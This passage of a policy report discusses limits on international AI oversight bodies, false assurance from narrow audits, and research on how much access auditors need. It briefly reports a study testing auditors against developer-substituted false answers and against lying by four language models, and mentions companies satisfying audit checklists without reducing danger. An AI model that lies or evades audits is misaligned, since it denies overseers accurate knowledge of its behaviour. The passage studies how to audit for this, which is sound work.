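| Limit | How it could work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The body may act only on models that fail a published test | A new danger may fall outside the mandate |
| Published reasons | It explains each order within ten days, leaving out details that would help attackers | Outsiders cannot check the secret part |
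| Appeal | Independent judges decide within 30 days, and the order stands until then | A company that wins has still lost a month's sales |
| Expiry date | The order lapses after 90 days unless the body presents new evidence | A dangerous model may return because of a missed deadline |

These limits would help a company against a careless or biased official, but would do less against a powerful state that controls the body's budget or appoints its judges. The OECD's convention against bribery offers a partial remedy. Its members approve assessments of each country by "consensus-minus-one", as IPS Journal explains, so one state alone cannot block a finding against itself, though two allies could still protect each other.

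### False assurance

An oversight body with too little power can also do harm if people take more risks because they believe someone has checked. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, give the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The only outside investigation was short and narrow. California's duty to report incidents did not apply, because the law defines a critical incident narrowly and the attack took place during an evaluation. Someone who knew only that California had a reporting law and that outsiders had investigated might have felt safer than the facts justified.

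Deep access does not guarantee a good audit either, because the auditor may still lack something else the task requires. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far these auditors could see into a model, how many questions they could ask it and how much computing power they had. Seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting when a developer had substituted a false answer. The number of questions and the computing power mattered more for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. In a test of lying by four large language models, more access did not always help the auditor recognise unfamiliar kinds of lies. The first two tests used small, specially built models, so their results may not carry over to frontier systems.

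The public may also never learn what an auditor found. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Brundage and colleagues warn that companies can learn to satisfy an audit's checklist without reducing the danger. They suggest giving different auditors the same evidence to see whether their conclusions match. Auditors are less likely to mislead if they write "we did not test for biological weapons" than if they issue a certificate marked "safe", though many customers will look only at whether the company passed.

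### Harms that people already suffer

Critics also argue that extreme risks draw attention away from people AI is harming now. A former chief of staff at the OECD complained in the IPS Journal article that a Security Council briefing on AI left out AI's effects on work and society, including discrimination by algorithms, damage to young people's mental health and online violence against women. Apart from the member countries' representatives, no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke at the briefing.

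One meeting is weak evidence that concern about catastrophe displaces other work, especially since the Security Council's mandate is peace and security. The Delhi summit covered job losses and online abuse as well as safety. Analysts had predicted that strong pledges were unlikely with such a broad agenda, and the final statement contained none. Adding topics to a negotiation can therefore weaken the result for everyone, including workers.

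The IPS Journal article supports the Finnish and Norwegian proposal but also calls for evaluations to cover AI's effects on people. This conflicts with a narrow mandate, because a body that could halt a model over its effects on employment would have far more power than one limited to weapons and cyberattacks. Governments could avoid the conflict by leaving discrimination and working conditions to labour inspectors and equality bodies, if they paid for the extra staff.

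The two kinds of audit may not compete for the same resources. If Goyal and colleagues' results hold for larger systems, auditors looking for discrimination mainly need to ask a model many questions, and could do much of their work without the employee-level access that companies are reluctant to give.
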